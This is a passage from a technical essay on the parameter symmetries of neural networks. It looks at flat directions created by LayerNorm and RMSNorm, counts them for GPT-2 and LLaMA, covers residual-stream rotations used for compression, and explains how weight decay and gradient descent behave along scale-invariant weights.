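½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

This is close to ½ if the curvature term nβh is much larger than γ, and close to zero if it is much smaller. The bump adds one such direction for each of the four neurons, and h grows as A². We can choose the one remaining unknown constant to match the measurement for the wide bump at A = 1. The third column gives the formula's resulting predictions at other heights.

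| Height A | Rise for the wide bump (α = 0.1) | Formula for the wide bump | Rise for the narrow bump (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 (fitted) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.33 |

The fit doesn't prove that the pull is responsible, because chains that are too short would hide small curvatures in a similar way. In a completely flat direction, a weight's variance reaches at most 4 after 8,000 steps with ε = 0.0005, whereas the pull alone would allow 10, so the chains were probably too short to reach equilibrium in the flattest directions. Whether the pull or the chain length limits them, the sampled weights don't move far enough for a small curvature to raise the loss noticeably.

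The narrow bump has less effect because few inputs land on it. If the other four coordinates are standard normal, the variance of x₅ is about 47 times larger for the wide bump than for the narrow one of the same height. The measured rises at A = 0.2 are 0.133 for the wide bump and 0.004 for the narrow one, a ratio of roughly 33. With a bias, only the variance of x₅ matters, because the bias can absorb the average. Without one, the average of x₅² would matter instead, and the ratio would be about 860. The measured ratio is much closer to 47, which is further evidence that the layer had a bias.

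The strength of the pull matters in other models too. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. Chun set γ to 2/(md), so γ is the same for the layers with and without a norm in each comparison but differs between layers of different sizes.

An exactly flat direction doesn't have this problem, because it contributes zero to the estimate for any γ and any chain length. The uncertainty in comparing the two norms therefore comes from the direction that RMSNorm keeps. If the inputs barely vary along it, the estimates for LayerNorm and RMSNorm will look alike even though their exact learning coefficients differ by m/2.

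### Inputs that sum to one

Softmax outputs always sum to one, so they lie in a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. Chun imitated them by drawing a five-entry vector from a normal distribution, subtracting its mean and adding 1/5 to every entry. Some of the resulting entries are negative, unlike those of softmax, but the vectors lie in the same hyperplane and vary enough for the sampler to work well.

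Without a bias, these inputs caused no drop. The estimate was 10.62, compared with 10.38 for unrestricted inputs. To see why, split the layer's output into two parts:

Wx = W(x − **1**/5) + W**1**/5

The second part is the same for every input, so it acts as a bias, which Chun calls a smuggled bias. All of W's weights still matter, because some determine how the output varies and the others determine this bias.

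If the layer also has an explicit bias b, the implicit bias is redundant, which gives one flat direction per neuron. The complexity estimate fell from 12.40 to 10.14, a drop of 2.26 compared with the theoretical prediction of 2.0.

Chun's LayerNorm has no learned offset β. Adding β moves the hyperplane of outputs away from the origin, so the next layer then usually needs a bias for its λ to drop. Without that bias, its λ is usually the same as with RMSNorm.

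### When the norm comes after the layer

Chun conjectures that inputs summing to one also lower λ by m/2 if the layer has no bias but is followed by a LayerNorm, so that the model computes LayerNorm(Wx). One argument against this is that multiplying x by a positive number multiplies Wx by the same number, which LayerNorm cancels (ignoring ε). The model therefore gives the same output for x and every positive multiple of x, so an example at x provides the same information about W as an example at any of these multiples.

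Every vector whose entries have a positive sum is a positive multiple of a vector whose entries sum to one. Since W is linear, its outputs on the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to one determine its outputs on this entire half-space. Those outputs determine W completely, so there is no extra flat direction.

A layer with five inputs and four neurons has 20 weights. Five column shifts and one rescaling don't change LayerNorm's output, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. By this argument, λ is 7 both for unrestricted inputs and for inputs that sum to one. Under Chun's conjecture, it would fall to 5 for inputs that sum to one.

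The experiment doesn't support the conjecture either. The predicted drop was 2, but Chun measured −0.92 ± 0.86, so the estimate was higher for inputs that sum to one. This is about one standard deviation from zero and more than three from 2. Chun considers the estimate for unrestricted inputs unreliable in this case and leaves the question open.

One possible source of error is a starting point that isn't quite a minimum. The estimator subtracts the loss at w*, and if the loss slopes downwards from there, the sampled weights can have a lower average loss than w* itself. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works this out for a loss that is a pure slope with gradient g. In the notation used here, the estimate is

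−(nβ)² × ‖g‖²/γ

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The result is negative although the loss has no curvature at all. A slope in the run with unrestricted inputs would lower the first of the two estimates and could make the difference negative. Chun doesn't report whether this happened.

Cai uses a second estimator that could help to find out. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², so it doesn't need the loss at w*. Both estimators give ½ in a quadratic direction. For a pure slope, the second gives the same number as the formula above but with a positive sign, so a slope would make the two disagree. Evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise to the variance, which Cai corrects for by evaluating each set of weights on several batches. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance midway through training.

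### From one layer to a whole network

Chun's theorem covers only the layer after the norm. In the layer before it, LayerNorm creates more directions than RMSNorm in which the weights can change without affecting the network's output. Counting both layers therefore makes the difference in complexity between the norms larger than m/2.

A drop of exactly m/2 per matrix is only a conjecture for deep networks. Chun used a single layer in the experiments because deeper networks have many other symmetries, which make sampling harder.

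The exact figure cannot hold for every network. For example, if a ReLU neuron is off for every input, its incoming weights are already flat. The neuron contributes nothing to λ with either norm, so LayerNorm cannot reduce its contribution further.

The unembedding matrix of a transformer, which sits between the final norm and a softmax, is another exception. If the matrix has m rows and d columns, and there are no biases or learned norm parameters, softmax already makes the d column shifts flat directions with either norm. As with a matrix between two LayerNorms, the row and column shifts overlap in one direction, so LayerNorm adds only m − 1 flat directions and λ falls by (m − 1)/2. The drop therefore depends on what comes after the matrix as well as on the norm before it, although the correction is negligible with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

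The difference could also be smaller in practice if RMSNorm models made little use of their extra direction. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2026) compared the internal vectors of LayerNorm and RMSNorm language models in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. In both, the vectors had on average no component along the all-ones vector. They concluded that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant and recommended RMSNorm.

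But the curvature depends on the component's average square, which can be large even if the component averages zero, for instance when it is positive for half of the tokens and negative for the rest. Even vectors that are nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector may vary along it as much as along any other direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given direction. After RMSNorm without a learned scale, this share corresponds to an average square of 1 in every direction. The extra direction would be nearly flat only if the component's average square were far below 1.

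## How many such directions does a transformer have, and do trained models show them?

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is well suited to a full count of these directions because it uses LayerNorm throughout and has a bias in every linear layer except the last. Its residual stream has 768 entries. Each of its 12 blocks contains an attention layer with 12 heads of width 64 and an MLP layer with 3,072 hidden neurons. The model has 124 million parameters, including the embeddings.

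### The directions that LayerNorm hides

In each block, four matrices receive the residual stream through a LayerNorm. W_Q, W_K and W_V have 768 neurons each, and the first MLP matrix has 3,072. Adding a multiple of 1/γ to a neuron's weights and correcting its bias leaves its output unchanged, so each block has 5,376 flat directions of this kind, one per neuron.

W_O and the second MLP matrix add their outputs to the residual stream. All later layers read the stream through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, so adding a constant to every entry in a column of either matrix, or to every entry in its bias vector, doesn't change the network's output. W_O has 768 columns and the second MLP matrix has 3,072. With one bias vector each, that gives 769 + 3,073 = 3,842 flat directions per block.

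GPT-2 also learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions in a text and adds it to the token's embedding. Adding a constant to every entry of one such vector only shifts the stream's mean, so the position embeddings have 1,024 flat directions.

| Weights | Flat directions per block | In the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 2,304 | 27,648 |
| First MLP matrix | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| W_O | 769 | 9,228 |
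| Second MLP matrix | 3,073 | 36,876 |
| Position embeddings | | 1,024 |
| Total | 9,218 | 111,640 |

The counts simply add up, because no matrix in GPT-2 has a LayerNorm on both sides. The total is 0.09% of the parameters. At one half per direction, it lowers the upper limit on the learning coefficient by 55,820, from about 62.2 million. With RMSNorm, all 111,640 directions would disappear. (Whether λ itself differs by exactly m/2 for each reading matrix is still Chun's conjecture.)

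The share of flat directions is small because a square matrix of width d has d² weights but only about d flat directions. A GPT-2 block of width d has roughly 12d² weights and 12d + 2 flat directions, so the share is close to 1/d. It would be 0.13% at width 768 and 0.02% at width 4,096.

### One scale for the whole stream

The table contains no scale directions, because a residual connection adds the existing stream to each writing matrix's output before the next LayerNorm. Suppose the stream holds (3, 0, 0) and W_O adds (0, 1, 0). LayerNorm turns the sum (3, 1, 0) into (1.34, −0.27, −1.07). Doubling W_O changes the sum to (3, 2, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1.07, 0.27, −1.34).

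When a matrix that writes to the residual stream is doubled, LayerNorm cancels the factor of two only if everything else in the stream doubles as well. GPT-2 has 24 such matrices and two embedding tables, one for tokens and one for positions. All 26, along with the matrices' biases, have to grow by the same factor, so they share one scale direction instead of having one each. Even that symmetry is only approximate, because LayerNorm adds a constant ε to the variance. In a peri-norm transformer, each layer's output is normalised, so each layer has its own scale direction.

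### What tied embeddings remove

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses a single table both to embed tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Many larger models are untied, with a separate matrix for each role. In a tied model, a change to the table is hidden only if it is hidden in both roles.

If GPT-2's input and output embeddings were untied, adding a constant to every entry of one token's input embedding would only shift the stream's mean. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this would add 50,257 flat directions, nearly half as many as the table above lists. But GPT-2 ties them, so the same row is also used to compute that token's score, as its dot product with the output of the final LayerNorm. Adding c to each entry of the row changes the score by c times the sum of that output's entries. This sum would be constant if the entries of the final γ were equal, but with a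 trained γ it varies from one input to the next, and so does the change in the score.

Some changes to the table still leave the model's output unchanged. Adding the same vector a to every row raises all scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels. Subtracting a from every position embedding then keeps the sum entering the first block the same. This gives 768 flat directions. Rescaling the whole stream also leaves the output unchanged, because the final γ and β can shrink as the table grows.

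*Representational Capacity* (2026) found that the embedding and unembedding vectors of the same tokens were largely orthogonal in several untied models, so these models use their second matrix. Tying therefore restricts what a network can represent as well as removing redundant weights.

### Freedom inside the attention heads

The attention heads contain far more flat directions than LayerNorm creates. Compensating changes to the queries and keys give each head 64² = 4,096 of them, and the values and outputs give as many again. As Zhao and colleagues describe, each head's value matrix can absorb an invertible matrix whose inverse goes into that head's part of W_O. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so the total is

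2 × 144 × 64² = 1,179,648

This is more than ten times the LayerNorm count. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) writes out the query-key symmetry for layers with biases, such as GPT-2's, where the biases change along with the matrices. None of this depends on the type of normalisation, so it adds the same number of directions to LayerNorm and RMSNorm models.

The queries and keys in each GPT-2 head give 4,096 directions, because their dot products stay the same when any invertible matrix is applied to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) applies the same matrix to both, which preserves the dot products only if the matrix is a rotation, and would give 2,016 directions per head.

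A full count also includes several smaller groups of directions. Changing any of the 9,216 key biases has no effect on the output because softmax cancels it, and the output biases can compensate for changes to the 9,216 value biases. The next matrices and their biases can compensate for changes to γ and β in the 24 norms inside the blocks, which adds 36,864 directions. With these, GPT-2 has about 1.35 million known flat directions, equal to 1.1% of its parameter count.

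The count for the heads is correct only if each query-key product has the full rank of 64. Varadarajan and colleagues also analyse heads that need a lower rank. If the best product had rank 32, a GPT-2 head would have 50,176 directions in its query and key matrices with no first-order effect on the scores, instead of 4,096. Most of them would not be exactly flat, because changing the queries and keys together could affect the scores at second order. A trained model can be much more degenerate than its symmetries alone would make it.

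### Rotating the residual stream

RMSNorm treats all directions of the stream alike, although it has no equivalent of LayerNorm's shifts. Rotating before or after the norm therefore gives the same result. For example, RMSNorm rescales (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which RMSNorm rescales to (−1.13, 0.85), a quarter turn of the previous output.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the residual stream can leave the output of an RMSNorm transformer exactly unchanged. If a rotation R is applied to the embeddings and to the outputs of the matrices that write to the stream, including their biases, the stream holds Rx wherever it held x, and the matrices that read from the stream reverse the rotation. Li and Shen later used this rotation to align models.

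A rotation in d dimensions has one angle for each pair of axes, so this symmetry creates d(d − 1)/2 flat directions, or about 8.4 million at width 4,096. They are exactly flat for any ε, because RMSNorm adds ε to the mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. The whole network shares a single rotation. *ARO* (2026), which builds an optimiser around this symmetry, describes it as a coupled rotation of all matrices that connect to the residual stream.

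Stretching the stream does not work. Doubling the first entry turns (3, 4) into (6, 4) and (4, 3) into (8, 3). The original vectors both have length 5, but the stretched ones have lengths 7.2 and 8.5, so RMSNorm divides them by different amounts. No matrix after the norm can undo both divisions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this argument to show that RMSNorm admits only rotations combined with a common scale. (Reflections work too, but they form a separate family and add no flat directions.)

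The learned scale γ sits between the norm and the reading matrices. To apply a rotation R, one can first merge γ into those matrices, or keep it separate and replace each reading matrix W with W diag(γ) R⁻¹ diag(1/γ), where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of γ. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) writes out a rotation in the second form.

The count of d(d − 1)/2 holds even though *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) allows only discrete changes, namely reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, unless γ is merged into the weights. Sweeney requires the output to stay the same, but also requires the vector that leaves the norm, after the multiplication by γ, to rotate by R, so that it's still possible to tell which coordinate became which. The loss doesn't depend on this second requirement, so it doesn't reduce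 the count.

LayerNorm permits fewer rotations than RMSNorm because its centring step singles out the all-ones direction, which a rotation must leave unchanged (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). This leaves (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 flat directions. In Sweeney's tests, permitted reorderings and sign flips changed the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which RMSNorm would allow but LayerNorm does not, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

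The two formulas differ by only d − 1, or 4,095 directions at width 4,096. LayerNorm transformers therefore have nearly all of the very large family of flat directions that RMSNorm transformers have. For a network shaped like GPT-2 but with untied embeddings, switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm would add 767 rotation directions and remove well over 100,000 shift directions.

GPT-2 lacks these rotation symmetries because its embeddings are tied, so one token table E serves as both embedding and unembedding. Rotating the residual stream by R would require the embedding to become E R⁻¹ and the unembedding to become E diag(γ) R⁻¹ diag(1/γ), where γ is the scale vector of the final norm. These matrices are equal only if R never mixes coordinates with different values of γ. If all the values differ, no continuous rotation is left.

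Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2: 1,179,648 directions in the attention heads and 293,761 rotations. Van Nierop transforms the input and output embeddings separately, so the count applies to a version of GPT-2 in which they are untied. It also leaves out the shifts that LayerNorm cancels.

For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, van Nierop counts 201 million symmetry directions. LLaMA uses RoPE, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key, at a different speed for each pair. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that RoPE restricts the query-key symmetry but still allows a head's queries to be scaled up and its keys scaled down by the same factor. A change to the query and key weights must commute with all of RoPE's rotations to be a symmetry, which leaves one rotation and one scaling per pair.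 A head of width 128 therefore has 128 query-key directions instead of 16,384, and LLaMA's total falls to about 118 million, or 0.18% of its parameters.

In newer models, several query heads often share one set of keys and values, so every head in the group must compensate for a change to the shared weights. Llama 3.1 8B has eight such groups in each of its 32 blocks. This gives it 4.2 million value-output directions, compared with 8.4 million directions from rotating its residual stream.

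### Do separate training runs differ by a rotation?

If the loss doesn't depend on the rotation, two training runs can end at different ones. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, looked for the rotation between independently trained models. They estimated one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream, then matched the MLP neurons and attention heads. After this alignment, the loss rose little or not at all along the straight line between the two models' weights, both for vision transformers and for GPT-2 models. Reordering neurons alone often leaves a barrier of high loss between such models.

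*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If the models share their input and output weights, those weights fix some directions, and only the rest can rotate. This is still a hypothesis, and it can hold only approximately, because separately trained models make somewhat different predictions and an exact symmetry would leave the outputs identical. If the loss rises little on the path between two models after alignment, that suggests a symmetry can bring the weights of one close to those of the other.

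### Using the rotation to shrink a model

Ashkboos and colleagues used the rotation to compress models. The rotation alone doesn't make a model smaller, but it lets them choose the stream's coordinates. Their method, SliceGPT, runs sample text through the model and finds the directions in which the activations are largest and smallest. It rotates the stream so that each of these directions becomes a coordinate, then deletes the coordinates with the smallest activations, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

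The best rotation differs from block to block, but the residual connection requires all blocks to share the same one. SliceGPT therefore inserts an extra matrix into each residual connection to convert one block's coordinates to the next block's. These matrices use some memory and computing time, but the model is still smaller than before.

SliceGPT first converts LayerNorm models to RMSNorm, much as Jiang and colleagues do, and merges γ into the reading matrices. The token table and the unembedding receive different corrections, so they become separate matrices even if they were tied. After the conversion, no vector in the stream has a component along the all-ones direction, so one dimension can be removed without changing the model's output.

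Further deletions make the model's predictions worse. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2 70B, an RMSNorm model, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Coordinates deleted | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 | |
| 10% | 3.69 | 0.11 nats |
| 20% | 4.25 | 0.25 nats |
| 25% | 4.60 | 0.33 nats |

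With a quarter of the coordinates deleted, the model kept 96% of its average accuracy on five language tasks, and 99% after brief further training. A trained residual stream evidently has many directions that matter little. But the loss rises even when only 10% of the coordinates are deleted, so some of the deleted directions were not flat.

Rotations also help to store numbers at lower precision. A few coordinates of the stream are often much larger than the rest, which makes rounding inaccurate, and a rotation can spread their size across the other coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to run language models with 4-bit numbers, and *ConQuR* (2026) learns which rotation to use. Both first merge γ into the neighbouring weights.

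### Finding 1/γ in trained models

Shirodkar and Narayanan checked 14 pretrained transformers for the direction that LayerNorm removes. The models were built for language, images and video, and nine used LayerNorm while five used RMSNorm. For each model, they collected the output vectors of the final norm, subtracted their average and computed the direction in which the vectors vary least. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between this direction and 1/γ, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

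The cosine was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models. In the five RMSNorm models it was at most 0.10.

The LayerNorm result was almost guaranteed, because the variance along 1/γ is zero whatever the weights are. A poor match would have pointed to a mistake in the measurement, and Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend the comparison as a check on measurement code. The result also shows that 1/γ is the only direction missing completely from the final norm's output in all nine models. If a second direction also had no variance, the calculation could have returned any mixture of the two.

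The test is more informative when the entries of γ are uneven. At the start of training every entry is one, so 1/γ is the all-ones vector, and a match would not show whether 1/γ is the right formula. After training, 1/γ is still close to the all-ones vector in all the models except three image models.

| Model | Cosine with 1/γ | Cosine with the all-ones vector |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-base | 1.000 | 0.536 |
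| DINOv3-ViT-L | 1.000 | 0.043 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

In ViT-B/16, the missing direction is almost perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights in the next layer would not reveal the flat directions. In DINOv3-ViT-L, one entry of γ is exactly zero, so the missing direction is that coordinate.

In ViT-B/16, β has a sizeable component along 1/γ, so the outputs have a constant, nonzero component in that direction. The direction is therefore flat only if the next layer has a bias. Shirodkar and Narayanan got a cosine of only 0.54 when they did not subtract the average first.

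Across eight published checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000, the direction's cosine with 1/γ stayed at 0.998 or higher. Its cosine with the all-ones vector fell from 1.000 to 0.991 as the entries of γ drifted apart. The flat directions of the next layer therefore turn during training, although their number stays the same.

The cosines for the two Gemma 4 models, which use RMSNorm, are 0.080 and 0.097. These are far below 1, but about four and seven times the typical value for random directions. Shirodkar and Narayanan nevertheless describe the RMSNorm models' cosines as no larger than chance. A likely reason for the larger values is that a coordinate with a small γ has both a small variance and a large entry in 1/γ.

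These five models also provide evidence on whether RMSNorm networks leave the all-ones direction unused. In all five, the direction of least variance after the final norm is nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector, with cosines between 0.005 and 0.035, so if these models neglect any direction, it is a different one. However, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* found that RMSNorm networks' vectors have no component along the all-ones direction on average.

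### Near-flat directions that appear in training

Shirodkar and Narayanan report that training creates further directions along which the activations are almost zero. They measured the input to the query, key and value matrices in every block of 11 models, using 131,072 tokens of text. For each block, they compared the average squared activation along 1/γ with the smallest such average along any direction.

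In untrained Pythia models of width 768 or more, the smallest value and the value along 1/γ agreed to within rounding error, as they should. In trained Pythia models of every size, the smallest value was at least about a thousand times lower than the value along 1/γ. In the first block of Pythia-70M, it was 0.00196, compared with 2.40 along 1/γ. The new minimum in these results lies along some other direction, although the paper's abstract describes the change as a deepening along 1/γ itself.

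The factor of a thousand can mislead. This comparison, unlike the test on the final norm, did not subtract the average, so 2.40 is not a variance. The variance along 1/γ is still zero, which means the 2.40 must be the square of a constant that β creates as it moves away from its starting value of zero. Pythia's query, key and value layers have biases that can absorb this constant. For these layers, 1/γ therefore remains exactly flat, while the new direction is only nearly flat because its activations are small but not zero.

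The same thing happens without LayerNorm. In six untrained RMSNorm models, the smallest value was between 5 and 33 times lower than the value along 1/γ, which is an ordinary direction in RMSNorm models. After training, it was at least 80 times lower in all six. Near-flat directions therefore seem to come from what the network learns, not from the mean subtraction. The comparison finds only the lowest direction in each block, so it doesn't show how many near-flat directions there are.

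These directions affect λ differently than 1/γ does. Shirodkar would call them sloppy rather than dead. In the limit of infinite data, a direction with average square 0.00196 still contributes a full one half to λ for each neuron that takes it as input. When λ is estimated from a limited number of examples, the direction may contribute much less, as Chun's low bumps did.

Some directions appear nearly flat only because of the data used to look for them. In a further test, Shirodkar and Narayanan tracked the direction of least variation through the residual stream, before any norm. Each block adds to the stream, so existing variation should survive unless a block cancels it. With text-only input, this held for 12 of the 14 models, but not for the two Gemma 4 models. In the middle of the smaller one, Gemma4-E4B, the least variation fell to about 3% of its value at the embedding.

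But Gemma 4 also processes images, and the smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, processes sound too. When Shirodkar and Narayanan included both, the drop in Gemma4-E4B disappeared. Variation along the direction that had looked nearly unused rose from 0.20 with text to 0.39 with images and 0.54 with images and sound. The network uses that direction for inputs that the text-only test left out. In Gemma4-31B, the drop remained when they added images. It was well above the measurement error, so this model has a direction that is nearly unused but not exactly flat. They could not explain what in its training had produced it.

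## What does training do along the flat directions?

Gradient descent changes the weights w by −ηg at each step, where g is the gradient (the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights) and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The slope of the loss along a unit vector u is the dot product g · u. This slope is zero along a flat direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to that direction.

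For a column shift, the flat direction u has a one for every weight in the column and zeros elsewhere, so the entries of the gradient g in that column sum to zero. For a scale symmetry, u is the weight vector w itself, so g · w = 0.

For example, softmax turns the scores (1, 2, 3) into the probabilities (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). If the third class is correct, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores are the probabilities minus (0, 0, 1), or (0.090, 0.245, −0.335), which sum to zero. The gradient for each column of the last weight matrix is this list times one entry of the layer's input, so it also sums to zero.

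A functional symmetry holds for every example, so the gradient of every mini-batch is perpendicular to the flat direction. Kunin and colleagues point out that random differences between mini-batches therefore add no noise along that direction.

### What continuous training conserves

If the steps are infinitely small, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, in which the weights change at the rate dw/dt = −g. Let s be the sum of the weights in a column that has a shift symmetry. Then

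ds/dt = −(sum of the gradient's entries in the column) = 0

so s keeps its initial value. For weights with a scale symmetry, the squared length is constant:

d‖w‖²/dt = −2 w · g = 0

Kunin and colleagues derived both results from one theorem, which they compared to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy. For a ReLU neuron, the conserved quantity is the squared length of its incoming weights and bias minus the squared length of its outgoing weights.

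Not every symmetry gives such a simple law. The theorem has an extra condition, which shifts and scalings meet, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) argues that the relationship between symmetries and conservation laws is more complicated than Noether-style accounts suggest. After a LayerNorm, for instance, the gradient is always perpendicular to the 1/γ direction, but that direction turns as γ changes, so the weights' component along it need not stay constant.

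### Why the weights grow

Real training takes finite steps. Column sums are still conserved, because each step subtracts η times a list that sums to zero. Lengths are not. A step at right angles to w always makes w longer, by Pythagoras' theorem:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. A perpendicular step of (0.8, −0.6) takes it to (3.8, 3.4), which has length 5.10.

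The growth slows as w gets longer, because doubling w halves the gradient. The gradient's length is ‖g‖ = C/‖w‖, where C is its length when w has length one. If C stays roughly constant, ‖w‖ grows as the fourth root of the number of steps.

*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* compares this growth with the growth under Muon, an optimiser that sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to one. This fixes the step size, so a smaller gradient no longer slows the growth. If Muon's steps are also roughly perpendicular to the weights, the length of the weights grows as the square root of the number of steps. Ten thousand times more steps would make the weights 10 times longer with plain gradient descent and 100 times longer with Muon.

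The length of w doesn't affect the network's output, but it affects how fast the network learns. A perpendicular step of length η‖g‖ turns w by about η‖g‖/‖w‖ radians, which equals ηC/‖w‖². The direction therefore changes as if w had length one and the learning rate were η/‖w‖². This effective learning rate falls as the weights grow.

### How weight decay sets the speed of learning

Most training also uses weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ at each step, where κ is a small positive number. A column sum with a shift symmetry then decays exponentially, because nothing else changes it. After N steps, it is about e^(−ηκN) times its initial value. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.0001, it falls to 37% of its initial value in 100,000 steps.

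For weights with a scale symmetry, decay cannot make the function simpler, since their length has no effect on it. (The loss plus a penalty on length has no minimum either, because shrinking these weights always lowers the penalty.) But decay does counteract the growth. It reduces ‖w‖² by about 2ηκ‖w‖² per step, while the gradient adds η²‖g‖². The two balance when

2ηκ‖w‖² = η²‖g‖²

Substituting ‖g‖ = C/‖w‖ gives

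- a length of (ηC²/(2κ))^(1/4)
- an angle of √(2ηκ) radians per step
- an effective learning rate of √(2ηκ)/C.

With the same η and κ as before, the weights turn by 0.0045 radians, or about a quarter of a degree, per step. The angle depends only on the product ηκ, so once the weights are in balance, doubling the decay speeds up the turning as much as doubling the learning rate does. The length of the weights approaches its balance over roughly 1/(4ηκ) steps, which is 25,000 here.

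Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the balance for several other optimisers. The most important is AdamW. It builds on Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and applies weight decay separately. The angle per step is

√(2ηκ(1 − β)/(1 + β))

where β determines how long the optimiser remembers past gradients. With η = 0.001, κ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, it is 0.0032 radians. The size of the gradient doesn't appear in the formula, so all layers turn at the same rate. If one instead adds the decay to the gradient before Adam's division, layers with different gradients turn at different rates. Kosson and colleagues trace part of AdamW's advantage to this, and *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) conjectures much the same. Their derivation treats the gradient as pure noise, although they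 report that its predictions hold well in real networks.

Gould and Tanaka found that scale invariance in effect adds a second normalisation to the one Adam already performs. They built an optimiser, 2-Adam, that explicitly normalises twice, and report preliminary evidence that it outperforms Adam on image classification and language modelling.

### Do real networks reach this balance?

Kunin and colleagues ran an early test of these predictions in 2020. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and several strengths of weight decay. Without BatchNorm, the column sums of the last layer followed the predicted exponentials. When the network had BatchNorm, the squared lengths of the neurons' weights rose steadily if there was no weight decay, and otherwise followed the more complicated predicted curves.

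The column-sum test is the more demanding of the two. The formula for the column sum uses only the sum's initial value, η and κ, so it predicted the whole curve in advance. The formula for the length also uses the gradients that occur during training, so it can't predict the length in advance, and the agreement only checks that the formula accounts for those gradients correctly. Kunin and colleagues also correctly predicted that a momentum of 0.99 would make the column sum oscillate.

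Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, studied what happens once the balance is reached. They narrowed the image classifier ResNet-18 to 43,692 weights and changed it so that its output depended only on the direction of the whole weight vector. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and κ. The weight vector's final length closely followed the predicted (η/κ)^(1/4), except at large η and κ, where the steps are too big for their continuous approximation.

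They also measured the entropy S of the weights, which describes how widely the weights keep spreading after the loss has settled. By analogy with an ideal gas, they predicted that

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log κ) = (d − 1)/2

where d is the number of weights. After they smoothed the noisy estimates, the two sides differed by at most about 3%. This is less independent of the first result than it looks. The entropy on a sphere of radius r contains the term (d − 1) log r, and if r grows as (η/κ)^(1/4), this term alone gives (d − 1)/2. The rest of the prediction is that the spread of directions depends on η and κ only through their product.

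The evidence for language models is weaker, because most matrices in a pre-norm transformer have a residual connection between them and the next normalisation layer. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that in pre-norm transformers such as Llama 3, the part of each update perpendicular to the weights adds little to the weights' length. Something other than Pythagorean growth may therefore balance weight decay in these models.

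*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* measured the angle between weights and gradients in a small GPT model at step 48,000. Averaged over 24 matrices, the cosine was 0.0000 in one run and −0.0003 in another. These values are consistent with the symmetry but are weak evidence for it, because two random 384 × 1,536 matrices typically have a cosine of only about 0.001.

Controlling the length directly helps in practice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the length of each attention and MLP matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20% to 30% more training tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. The best learning rate also varied less across widths and depths, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of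 2 to 4. Wen and colleagues motivate the method with the balance described above, but note that many weight matrices in language models are only approximately scale-invariant.

### When the weights get too short

Shrinking the weights makes the loss more sharply curved. If w is half as long, the gradient is twice as large and changes over half the distance, so the curvature is four times as large. In general, it grows as 1/‖w‖². Gradient descent becomes unstable when η times the largest curvature exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the previous one. If ρ is the largest curvature at length one, stability requires

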